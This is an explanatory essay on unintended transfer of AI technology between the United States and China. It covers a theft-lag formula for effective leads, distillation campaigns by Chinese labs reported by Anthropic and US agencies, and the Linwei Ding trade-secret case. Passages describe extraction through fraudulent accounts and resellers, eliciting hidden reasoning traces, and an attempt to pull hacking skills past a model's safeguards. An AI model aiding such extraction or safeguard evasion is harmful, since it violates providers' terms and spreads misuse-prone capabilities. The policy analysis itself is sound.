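# One-way leakage of AI technology between the United States and China

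## The argument that expected theft limits an AI lead

Almost all the companies that build the most capable AI systems are in the United States or China, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. Both governments see AI as a source of economic and military power. The American companies are ahead, usually by a matter of months in observers' estimates. But the technology also passes between the two countries in ways its developers did not intend. Intruders copy files, companies train their own models on a competitor's output, and engineers take their knowledge of unpublished methods to new employers. These unintended transfers are called leakage.

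Some analysts think that a state which reached superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every cognitive task) well before anyone else could dominate its rivals, perhaps even disarm them. A rival that saw this coming might hack or bomb the leader's data centres first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a deterrence scheme on that threat, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any bid for sole dominance. A more reassuring argument is that if the rival can expect to steal the leader's best models, no lead will last long, and a short lead is hardly worth a war. This argument applies to both countries only if each can steal from the other, which may not be the case.

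### What can leak

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run and adapt the model without doing any research. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building and training models. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) describe these secrets as a capacity to build frontier AI, whereas stolen weights give only the use of one model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique for training a model on people's judgements of its answers. A thief who had learned the technique before it was published would not have gained a model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards.

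A stolen method, though, is worth little unless the thief also has the compute, data and engineers to use it. Its advantage may last weeks or years, depending on how soon somebody else finds the same thing or something better. As a rough measure of how much methods matter, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is nearly a threefold gain each year, so a rival one year behind on methods needs about three times the chips for the same result. Methods are also hard to protect. Some run to tens of thousands of lines of code, but others can be explained in a few sentences of conversation, and the importance of an idea has little to do with its size.

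A company can learn from a model by collecting the model's answers and training another model on them, without needing the file or the recipe. Engineers call this distillation, and a piece in Just Security treats its use by Chinese laboratories as industrial-scale theft. The company gets an imitation of the behaviour it sampled and must supply its own model to train.

Knowledge can also leak through hiring. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay from around 2021 on the atomic spies of the 1940s, emphasizes tacit knowledge, especially research "taste", the trained sense of which problems are worth attacking. Spies cannot easily write taste down, but a laboratory can hire someone who has it. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner imagined a Chinese laboratory offering $100 million to somebody with all the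 secrets in their head.

These differences affect how soon a rival catches up. A rival can use stolen weights as soon as it loads them onto enough chips, but it has to train a model with a stolen method before it benefits, which can add months.

### The premises and the formula

The argument has four premises.

1. An advance in the leading country reaches its rival by leakage within some expected time. This is the theft lag: the months between the leader having a capability and the rival having a working copy.
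2. The rival can use what it takes. It has the chips, data and staff to turn a stolen file or method into capability of its own.
3. Premises 1 and 2 hold whichever country leads.
4. Both governments know this.

The first three imply that neither country can stay ahead for longer than the theft lag. The fourth adds that a government that expects to have a copy soon has less reason to attack to prevent the lead. According to the newsletter Import AI, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, finds that preventive attack becomes more likely when leaders expect a durable first-mover advantage. This supports the fourth step, since making the advantage less durable should remove some of the motive to attack.

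A short formula covers the first three premises. Let D be the development lead, the months a rival would need to match the leader by its own work, and let L be the theft lag. The effective lead E is whichever is shorter:

$$E = \min(D, L)$$

Some invented numbers show how it behaves.

| Leading country | Development lead | Theft lag | Effective lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9 months | 4 months | 4 months |
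| China | 9 months | no leakage | 9 months |
| United States | 3 months | 4 months | 3 months |

In the first row, theft lets China catch up with the United States five months sooner than it could through its own work. In the second row, China leads and nothing leaks out, so the United States needs the full nine months to catch up. If either government would consider a strike to prevent a lead longer than six months, the United States would have reason to consider one against a Chinese lead, but China would not have the same reason when the United States held an equal lead. The last row shows that theft limits a lead only when it is faster than independent development.

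Theft can also fail. Suppose a given attempt succeeds with probability p, and the rival otherwise has to do the work itself. The expected effective lead is then

$$p \cdot \min(D, L) + (1 - p) \cdot D$$

which comes to 6.5 months for the first row if p is one half. A cautious government may not plan around that average. It may plan around the half of cases in which its spies come home with nothing and it faces nine months behind, so premise 1 has to mean that leakage is reliable as well as quick.

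What a country can do with a lead of a few months also depends on the pace of progress. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) considers a world in which AI changes things ten to a hundred times faster than the Industrial Revolution did. Kokotajlo guessed that a 30-year technological lead was enough in the industrial era for decisive strategic advantage (DSA), meaning enough of an edge to take over the world, and that 0.3 to 3 years would be enough in the faster one. At the low end of that range, which is under four months, the four-month theft lag in the table would cap the American lead but still leave it long enough to be decisive. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that the theft lag is shorter than a decisive lead.

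Most of the same essay corrects an earlier mistake, in which Kokotajlo confused leads measured in ideas with leads measured in time. Two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart get further apart in metres as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. If most new ideas are public, they push both cars forward equally, and the gap in seconds shrinks as the cars speed up. Fast progress may therefore shorten the development lead even without spying.

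### Who has argued it

The idea that leaking a secret might keep the peace dates back to the development of the atomic bomb. Ted Hall, a Manhattan Project physicist who offered his services to Soviet intelligence in 1944, at nineteen, explained that the Soviet Union had to keep up with the work or face blackmail at a peace conference. Half a century later, he still defended his spying by pointing to the balance of power. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, which recounts Hall's case, also expects spying to shorten the leader's lead in AI, but treats this as a danger. It contrasts a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which a leader with a narrow margin spends less on safety, with one by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in which a laggard with no hope of winning takes the worst risks. Even if theft narrows the gap, it is an open question whether the narrower gap is safer.

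Aschenbrenner has no such doubts. His main fear in *Situational Awareness* is that China steals an AI capable of doing AI research just as progress is about to take off, at which point any American lead "would vanish". He accepts premises 1 and 2 but reaches an alarming conclusion, that both countries would then race flat out with no margin left for safety.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) comes much closer to linking theft with war and peace. It adopts the assumptions of people who want the United States to race for superintelligence, that the first state to build it gains a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and well informed, and argues that the race would go badly even if they were true. A rival that fears an American project can try to destroy it, or can keep pace by stealing from it, since a copy of the weights could close much of the gap at very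 little cost. Washington therefore faces a dilemma, because if espionage works, rivals keep up and the United States gains little from racing, but if it fails, they may attack. Tight security adds to the danger of an attack, because isolating and centralising a project also makes it a better target for a single strike.

The second half of that dilemma is the reassuring argument in reverse. Theft and attack are substitutes, so a rival with good spies has less need to attack. Katzke and Futerman are not reassured by this, and use it to argue that the two countries should agree not to race. The leader in their dilemma is always the United States, and they do not examine the case of a Chinese lead that American spies cannot reach.

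A short passage in Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) comes closest to stating the whole argument. Delaney splits the case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction into three claims: China would expect a purely American superintelligence to leave it powerless, China would attack to prevent this, and the United States would back down. Delaney gives them credences of about 70, 60 and 60 per cent, which multiply to about 25 per cent. One reason to doubt the second claim is that China may be confident that it can catch up quickly. If progress is fairly slow, or if the country behind can keep stealing poorly secured model weights even while AI is speeding up AI development, there may never be a large lead and so no need for pre-emptive attacks. Delaney lists considerations without endorsing every one, and immediately counters this one by noting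 that China has less compute and might not be competitive even with the same models.

Delaney also remarks that the logic of deterrence would work with the two countries' roles reversed. This remark concerns the motive to attack, which either country would have if it fell far enough behind. It is easy to mistake for premise 3, but Delaney does not address whether either country could also count on theft to catch up.

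Others have made the argument about incentives to race without discussing war. The forum post *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that if the loser can steal the winner's model, winning is worth less and losing hurts less, so better security raises the stakes for both sides. Peter Jordan considers the extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would have a reason to pay for training one, and if theft were impossible, the first developer to succeed might dominate the rest. Jordan admits to being puzzled that OpenAI had just raised $40 billion even though state spies could almost certainly have stolen its models. One answer is that investors worry more about a competitor selling the same product than about a foreign government having a copy. If so, a theft lag may hardly affect a company's finances even when it matters a great deal militarily.

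A lead could also be short without theft. Mateusz, in a post written at the think tank Convergence Analysis, expects any American lead to be brief because China is close behind and can catch up by its own efforts. In the formula, this means D is already small and L may never matter. The post does quote the scenario *AI 2027*, in which China is about six months behind until early 2027, when it steals the weights of a leading American model. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* sets out a view that competes with these arguments, in which AI, unlike earlier technologies, lets a leader entrench itself before imitators arrive.

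None of these works states all four premises together with the conclusion, so the argument here is a reconstruction from parts. None of them spells out the third premise.

### Two meanings of "open"

In this debate, "open" has two unrelated meanings, and the United States and China differ on both. A society is open when people can publish, travel, talk to foreigners and change jobs without the state's permission. The United States is open in this sense, and its AI laboratories are private companies that sell to the public and recruit from abroad. Its leading models, however, are mostly closed. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good* explains that someone who uses ChatGPT or Claude sends in a prompt and gets back a response, while the weights stay with the company. The Chinese state has far more control over what researchers say and where they go, yet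 many of the best-known Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, are open-weight, meaning anyone may download and run them.

Publishing a model's weights shortens a lead, though it is not leakage, because the developer means to share them. If a Chinese company releases its best model on the day it finishes it, American engineers can have a copy that evening without spying. But they don't get the company's unreleased models, its training data, or any methods it has not written up. A company or government with a decisive lead could also simply stop publishing, whereas no government can close an open society that quickly. Open weights are therefore weak support for premise 3, because the releases could stop just when they began to matter.

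### Why the third premise is in dispute

If premise 3 holds, leakage limits both countries' leads, since each knows that it can soon copy whatever the other achieves. If it fails, leakage limits only one country's lead, and the country that cannot steal could remain behind indefinitely. The suspicion is that this country is the United States. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* doubts that Americans would be net beneficiaries of AI espionage, on the grounds that spying helps whoever is behind and the United States was ahead. That reasoning is compatible with premise 3, because it implies that China would lose its secrets in turn if it took the lead. But if leakage depends instead on how freely people and information move, or on how tightly the state guards its laboratories, it would not change direction if China moved ahead.

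Premise 2 complicates this, because theft caps a lead only if the country that steals the technology can use it. If a chip shortage kept China from getting much out of stolen American weights, theft would cap neither country's lead, and both would have more to fear from falling behind. China may have better access to its rival's secrets but less capacity to run a stolen model at scale, while the United States has the chips to exploit a Chinese model immediately but may have no way to get one. China's chip shortage is less of an obstacle to using stolen algorithmic secrets, since a more efficient method is worth most to a country that is short of chips.

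## Distillation of US models through commercial access

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their public models, so a competitor can buy answers in bulk and use them for distillation without breaking into the companies' systems. Distillation is unauthorised when the competitor breaks the seller's terms or gets around its access limits. US officials say that Chinese developers use unauthorised distillation on an industrial scale and owe much of their recent progress to it. Chinese officials call distillation a standard technique, and several engineers who use it think its effect is overrated.

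### How a stronger model's answers improve a weaker one

Developers train a language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, much of it from the public internet. In post-training, developers refine the model with supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates good worked examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and a grader rewards successful attempts.

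Distillation in its original sense, from a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, trains a "student" model to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to possible outputs. Companies that sell access to a model do not reveal enough for that. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026) that the word now usually means training on the teacher's text. If x is a question and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student to reduce

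$$-\sum_t \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This is the usual next-token objective, with the teacher's answer in place of human-written text. The sum is large when the student assigns the teacher's answer a low probability, so reducing it in training makes the student more likely to write similar answers.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper by Remler and Hayum published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four uses of a stronger model's answers. The most direct is synthetic data, meaning problems, tasks and solutions that the teacher writes and the developer adds to the training set. The second is reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model produces before its final answer. These are especially useful because the student can imitate the method as well as the result. Many American companies hide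 the full traces for that reason, and distillers try to make the model write them out anyway. Third, a strong model can clean data that the developer already has by finding duplicates, junk and subtle errors. Finally, it can grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Grading hard tasks requires a very capable model, for example to judge whether the student has translated a large program into another programming language without breaking any features.

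*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes a small example of distillation from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to developers short of chips because they can reuse the answer to one expensive query repeatedly.

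Anthropic does not sell its Claude models in China. Chinese developers reach them through resellers, often called transfer stations, which run large numbers of accounts under false identities. The same resellers serve ordinary Chinese programmers, and some save and sell transcripts of their customers' conversations with American models.

### What the companies and agencies have reported

Three American companies published accusations of distillation in February 2026. In a memorandum to a House of Representatives committee, OpenAI described a "maturing ecosystem" of Chinese distillation that adapted to each new protection. Google reported a single campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at reasoning traces but did not say who was responsible. CNAS recounts both reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the most detail, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax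 of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Anthropic identified who was behind the accounts by matching network addresses and request data. In Moonshot's case, the request data matched the public profiles of senior staff. DeepSeek used Claude partly to grade responses and partly to write politically acceptable replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

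The White House repeated the accusation on 23 April in a memorandum, NSTM-4, by Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Kratsios warned that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that he also conceded that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities.

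By September, Anthropic was reporting much larger numbers. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since the first disclosure.

| Company | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
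| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| SenseTime | not named | no count |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly twelve times the February total. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and many of the exchanges were not straightforward training examples. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's replies, saving at least some of the exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help build its training infrastructure, which is closer to ordinary engineering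 work than to distillation.

Anthropic saw no attempts to distill its Mythos models, which it does not offer to the general public. Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, the strongest model Anthropic sells openly, but Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model.

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies call distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out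 the true cost of data taken from American models.

The advisory covers more American companies than Anthropic could, but it is less precise. It gives no count for any of the six firms. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the strategy, but they do not measure what the student models gained. Some of the details are wrong or doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 that August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model, among Moonshot's sources.

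The agencies also say that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Kratsios had made a similar accusation in July, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*. But in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 counts only 37 days between the launch of Fable 5 and that of K3. Lambert argues in a later post, *How distillation is used today*, that this was probably too late for Fable to have any effect. MiniMax's 24-hour switch suggests that Moonshot could have begun collecting data at once, in time for some late fine-tuning. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, and describes Zhipu's failed attempt.

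Almost all the detailed numbers come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for tighter chip controls, so evidence from the Chinese side is useful. For its November investigation, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. It found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use, with software to automate it and specialist workers to prepare the material. Alibaba's researchers had openly described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. Government documents encouraged distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but did not instruct anyone to distil American models. This fits the agencies' claim that Beijing probably knows about the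 campaigns, but does not support the stronger idea that Beijing directs them.

Some Chinese models' answers about their identity also suggest that they were trained on American models' output. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports tests in which Alibaba's Qwen-Max introduced itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 said that OpenAI had created it. Lambert attributes such answers to fine-tuning on Claude's text. They are weak evidence of a covert campaign, however, because the public internet is now full of American models' answers, and a model trained on that text can learn to misidentify itself.

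### How the volume compares with known training sets

Lambert assumed that each exchange in Anthropic's February disclosure contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, for a total of 150 to 400 billion. The research group Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek fine-tuned its R1 reasoning model on only 6.4 billion tokens. Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped build, had a fine-tuning set of 20 billion tokens, and he thought a set ten times larger would be very reasonable. The exchanges could therefore provide enough data to meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

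An equal split among the three companies would give each 50 to 133 billion tokens, which is 8 to 21 times R1's fine-tuning set. CNAS therefore overstates the difference when it says that even a divided total exceeds R1's set "by orders of magnitude". The real split was also very unequal. At Lambert's rate, MiniMax collected 130 to 325 billion tokens and Moonshot 34 to 85 billion, but DeepSeek collected only 1.5 to 3.8 billion, less than it had used for R1. Lambert expected DeepSeek's share to make a negligible difference to its next model and guessed that a small team had gathered it without the rest of the company knowing.

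The September figures change the estimate for DeepSeek. At the same rate, its 12.1 million exchanges in a fortnight come to 120 to 300 billion tokens, and Alibaba's 151 million come to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion. Both totals probably overstate the amount of usable training text, since so many of the exchanges served other purposes. But even a tenth of Alibaba's total would be several times the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set.

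Volume is a crude measure of how much distillation helps a student. Lambert points out that a teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse, for reasons that researchers struggle to predict. *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* reports an experiment in which researchers put the same 1.89 million queries to three teacher models, kept only verified answers, and trained students on each of the three resulting datasets. It concludes that the choice of teacher matters even when all the answers are correct. According to Lambert, the teams behind the leading fully open reasoning datasets have had great difficulty switching to stronger teachers, and have often found that a smaller, unexpected model works best.

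### How much of China's progress distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that the government believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

CNAS supports the official view by inference. Chinese AI companies are competent and compete fiercely, so putting so much effort into distillation would be a "remarkable strategic error" if it did not help them. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, has urged Chinese companies to stop relying on shortcuts. China also has few counterparts to American firms such as Scale AI, which pay experts to write training data, so Chinese developers may be getting that material from American models.

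*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be (2026)*, by a researcher at the American AI company Zyphra, accepts most of these facts but concludes that Chinese companies benefit from distillation, as CNAS infers, without depending on it. American laboratories pay mathematicians, doctors and financiers to solve problems and write down their reasoning, which amounts to distilling from people. Chinese laboratories distil from American models because it is far cheaper and easier than paying experts, but China has plenty of experts and could build its own data industry if it lost access. CNAS's argument cannot show whether Chinese companies depend on distillation, because they would use a cheap shortcut either way.

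The technical part of the disagreement is about reinforcement learning, which contributes a growing share of a model's final ability. In this phase, a student model learns mainly from its own attempts, and another model's answers are a poor substitute because they differ from what the student would have written. The Zyphra researcher and Lambert both conclude that distilled data mostly helps at the start, by giving the student enough skill to succeed sometimes and earn rewards. Developers can skip this step, as DeepSeek did when it trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, directly from a pre-trained model, although the training was less efficient and the model behaved somewhat oddly. After the start, a developer still has to build varied problems, graders that the model cannot exploit, and the computing systems to run everything.

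Distillation can do more when a company enters a field where American models are far ahead. Lambert's example is research-level physics, where a few answers from a leading model could get the student model started. American models can also act as graders, but Lambert doubts that this helps much and thinks Chinese laboratories could not afford to use the strongest models for it. Anthropic's reports nevertheless document DeepSeek and others using American models as graders.

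The timing of changes in the gap between American and Chinese models counts against distillation as the main reason the gap narrowed, though not decisively. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, tracks the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on more than 50 tests. The best American model led the best Chinese one by roughly 26 points in September 2023 and 3 points in January 2025, when R1 came out. The lead then grew to about 9 points by November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158. The US agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", so most of the narrowing came before the period they describe, and the gap widened during the following year. However, Chinese companies may have distilled earlier without being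 caught, and the gap might have widened further without distillation. SCSP itself warns that the narrowing does not show that distillation caused it.

According to CNAS, measuring the effect of distillation cleanly would require training the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders do not have the starting model, the developer's own data or the distilled data, which is scattered across many American providers' records. The two training runs would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars at the current scale, and the result might soon be out of date as methods change. Comparing finished models would not isolate the effect, because differences between them can have other causes. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming and lag on tests of abstract reasoning. This could mean that science and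 programming skills are easier to distil, but it could equally mean that Chinese companies put their limited resources into the skills that customers pay for.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which reanalyses published results from smaller experiments, comes closest to a measurement. DeepSeek had used answers from its R1 model to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, these distilled models matched models that had needed several times more pre-training compute. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they matched models that had needed at least a hundred times more. This difference suggests that distillation transfers some narrow skills much better than general ability. The size of the distilled model also matters. R1 scored 71.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make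 up its weights) scored 62.1, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation could cut the compute a developer needs severalfold across a broad range of skills, but probably not tenfold. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If distillation cut the compute needed by a factor of four, for example, a company with a tenth of its rival's compute would still need 2.5 times the compute it has to match that rival. Anthropic reports significant gains in its own distillation research, from fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected, but gives no figures that would allow a comparison.

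Another Epoch AI analysis offers an indirect test. Companies that learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments and therefore spend a larger share of their research compute on final training runs. Using the spending figures that MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed before going public, Epoch AI found that MiniMax fitted this pattern but Z.ai did not.

This evidence makes it likely that distillation saves Chinese companies a good deal of money and compute, and lets them enter new fields faster. Those who claim it is the main reason the gap has narrowed have not published enough evidence to support that claim.

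### Why the answers flow mainly one way

Distillation normally transfers capabilities from a stronger model to a weaker one, and the stronger models have been American. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months and never by less than four. American companies make their money selling these models' answers to the public, so they cannot keep the answers from competitors without losing a large part of their business. Lambert expects that no leading laboratory will soon stop selling programmers access to its models.

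An American company that wants to learn from a Chinese model usually does not need false accounts, because it can download the weights, run the model on its own chips and collect as many answers and reasoning traces as it likes. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that American developers build on Chinese models. Using published weights in this way does not count as leakage.

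Open release also spreads distilled skills within China. Once one company has trained a model on Claude's answers and released it openly, others can distil from that model freely, as CNAS points out. This makes any ban harder to enforce. Lambert suspects that open models may be easier to distil from, and notes that the best of them are now strong enough to serve as teacher models.

Some information has travelled in the other direction by accident. When Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their customers' requests to Claude, they also sent those customers' data to Anthropic, an American company. Anthropic found surveillance footage from a user who was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, and passwords for a Russian government database. An employee of a Chinese technology company had submitted the full specifications and strategic aims of a flagship AI programme, thinking they were using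 DeepSeek.

Distillation is also slower and less complete than stealing a file. A rival cannot begin until the leader puts the model on sale, and must then train its own model, which takes perhaps three months in an example from Epoch AI. Distillation mainly reduces the work a rival must do to catch up and rarely produces a working copy, so it does not fit neatly under L, the theft lag in the formula E = min(D, L).

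The leader also has some control over how much distillation limits its lead. If an American company keeps its best model for internal use, or sells it only to selected customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos, competitors cannot distil it through ordinary commercial accounts. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, and considers how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. It singles out distillation among the American sources because distillation plausibly has a large influence and is relatively easy to fix.

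### Beijing's reply and the question of theft

US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, and warned that some of it could amount to theft of intellectual property. According to a US official who described the exchange to Reuters, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard way to develop AI and said they were open to acting where it did constitute theft, but made no concrete commitments. A Fudan University commentary on NSTM-4 argues that Washington wants to keep access to advanced AI, and the competition around it, aligned with its own interests.

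Beijing's defence of the technique itself is sound. Distillation is not illegal, and American companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models, but breaking those terms is a contractual matter. American academics broke similar terms for years. Lambert recalls that they worried about it in 2022 and 2023, but stopped worrying when no company took action against the smaller developers.

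The way the campaigns obtained access is harder to defend. CNAS argues that using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud and may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Selling the credentials may be a crime in many other countries too. But these offences concern the false accounts and stolen cards, and would not obviously cover a company that bought and trained on a legitimate customer's saved conversations.

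Existing American sanctions are poorly suited to preventing distillation. The Commerce Department can restrict exports to a Chinese company by putting it on the Entity List, but it does not currently count answers from an online model as a controlled export. American companies may also hesitate to share evidence with one another because they are unsure how antitrust and privacy law would apply. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish foreign companies that extract model capabilities without authorisation. Although the bill's title uses the word "theft", CNAS cites no existing law under which such extraction is clearly theft.

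## What the public record of AI theft shows and what it misses

Thieves can take weights and unpublished methods that distillation does not reveal, but much less is publicly known about theft than about distillation. No government or company has publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a frontier model. The best-known incidents at American AI developers since 2022 involved smaller losses, and nobody has proved that the Chinese state was responsible for any of them.

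| Incident | What left the company | Weights taken? | Link to the Chinese state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding at Google, 2022–23 | over 2,000 pages on chips and data-centre software | none listed | a jury found one; the judge overturned the finding |
| Intrusion at OpenAI, 2023 | details of AI designs from staff discussions | no | none found |
| Leak of Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | the model itself | yes | none known |
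| xAI's lawsuits, 2025 | allegedly code and confidential documents | none reported | none alleged |
| Hidden recorder at OpenAI, 2026 | possibly conversations | no sign of it | none alleged |
| Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic, 2026 | pay records, messages, some customer details | no | none; the intruders were security researchers |

### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the pages covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built from graphics processors, a custom networking card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Because the pages explained how to build the machines that train a model, a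 rival would have had to design and build its own hardware before it gained much from them. The theft lag would therefore have been long.

Within weeks of the first uploads, a young Chinese technology company offered Ding the job of chief technology officer. By early 2023 he was founding a second company, Zhisuan, and he told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Google did not know about either job. He resigned on 26 December 2023, and three days later Google learned that he had appeared as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*). Prosecutors said security footage then showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office to make him seem present while he was in China.

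The uploads had begun nineteen months earlier. The indictment also describes a chance Google missed in early December, when its investigators noticed a separate upload, questioned Ding about it, and accepted his signed statement that he had deleted his copies.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage, the more serious offence, requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors pointed to his application to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach an international level of computing infrastructure. They also said he meant to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government.

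The judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts in August but let the theft counts stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He saw no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties. He wrote that the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Ding had made the uploads months earlier. *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026) observes that timing, and even a defendant's ineptitude, can undermine proof of intent to help a foreign state.

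Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and must pay over $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). He is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities belonging to MiraclePlus, a Chinese investor in start-ups, for taking part in or supporting the theft. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) names all five.

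It is not clear that any Chinese developer gained from the theft. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the documents to anyone, according to The Wire China, and his lawyer told the jury that he had never used or tried to sell them. The case is good evidence that an employee could take secrets from a leading AI company for a year without being stopped, but not that the secrets reached a rival who could use them.

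### Lawsuits, a hidden recorder and an intrusion

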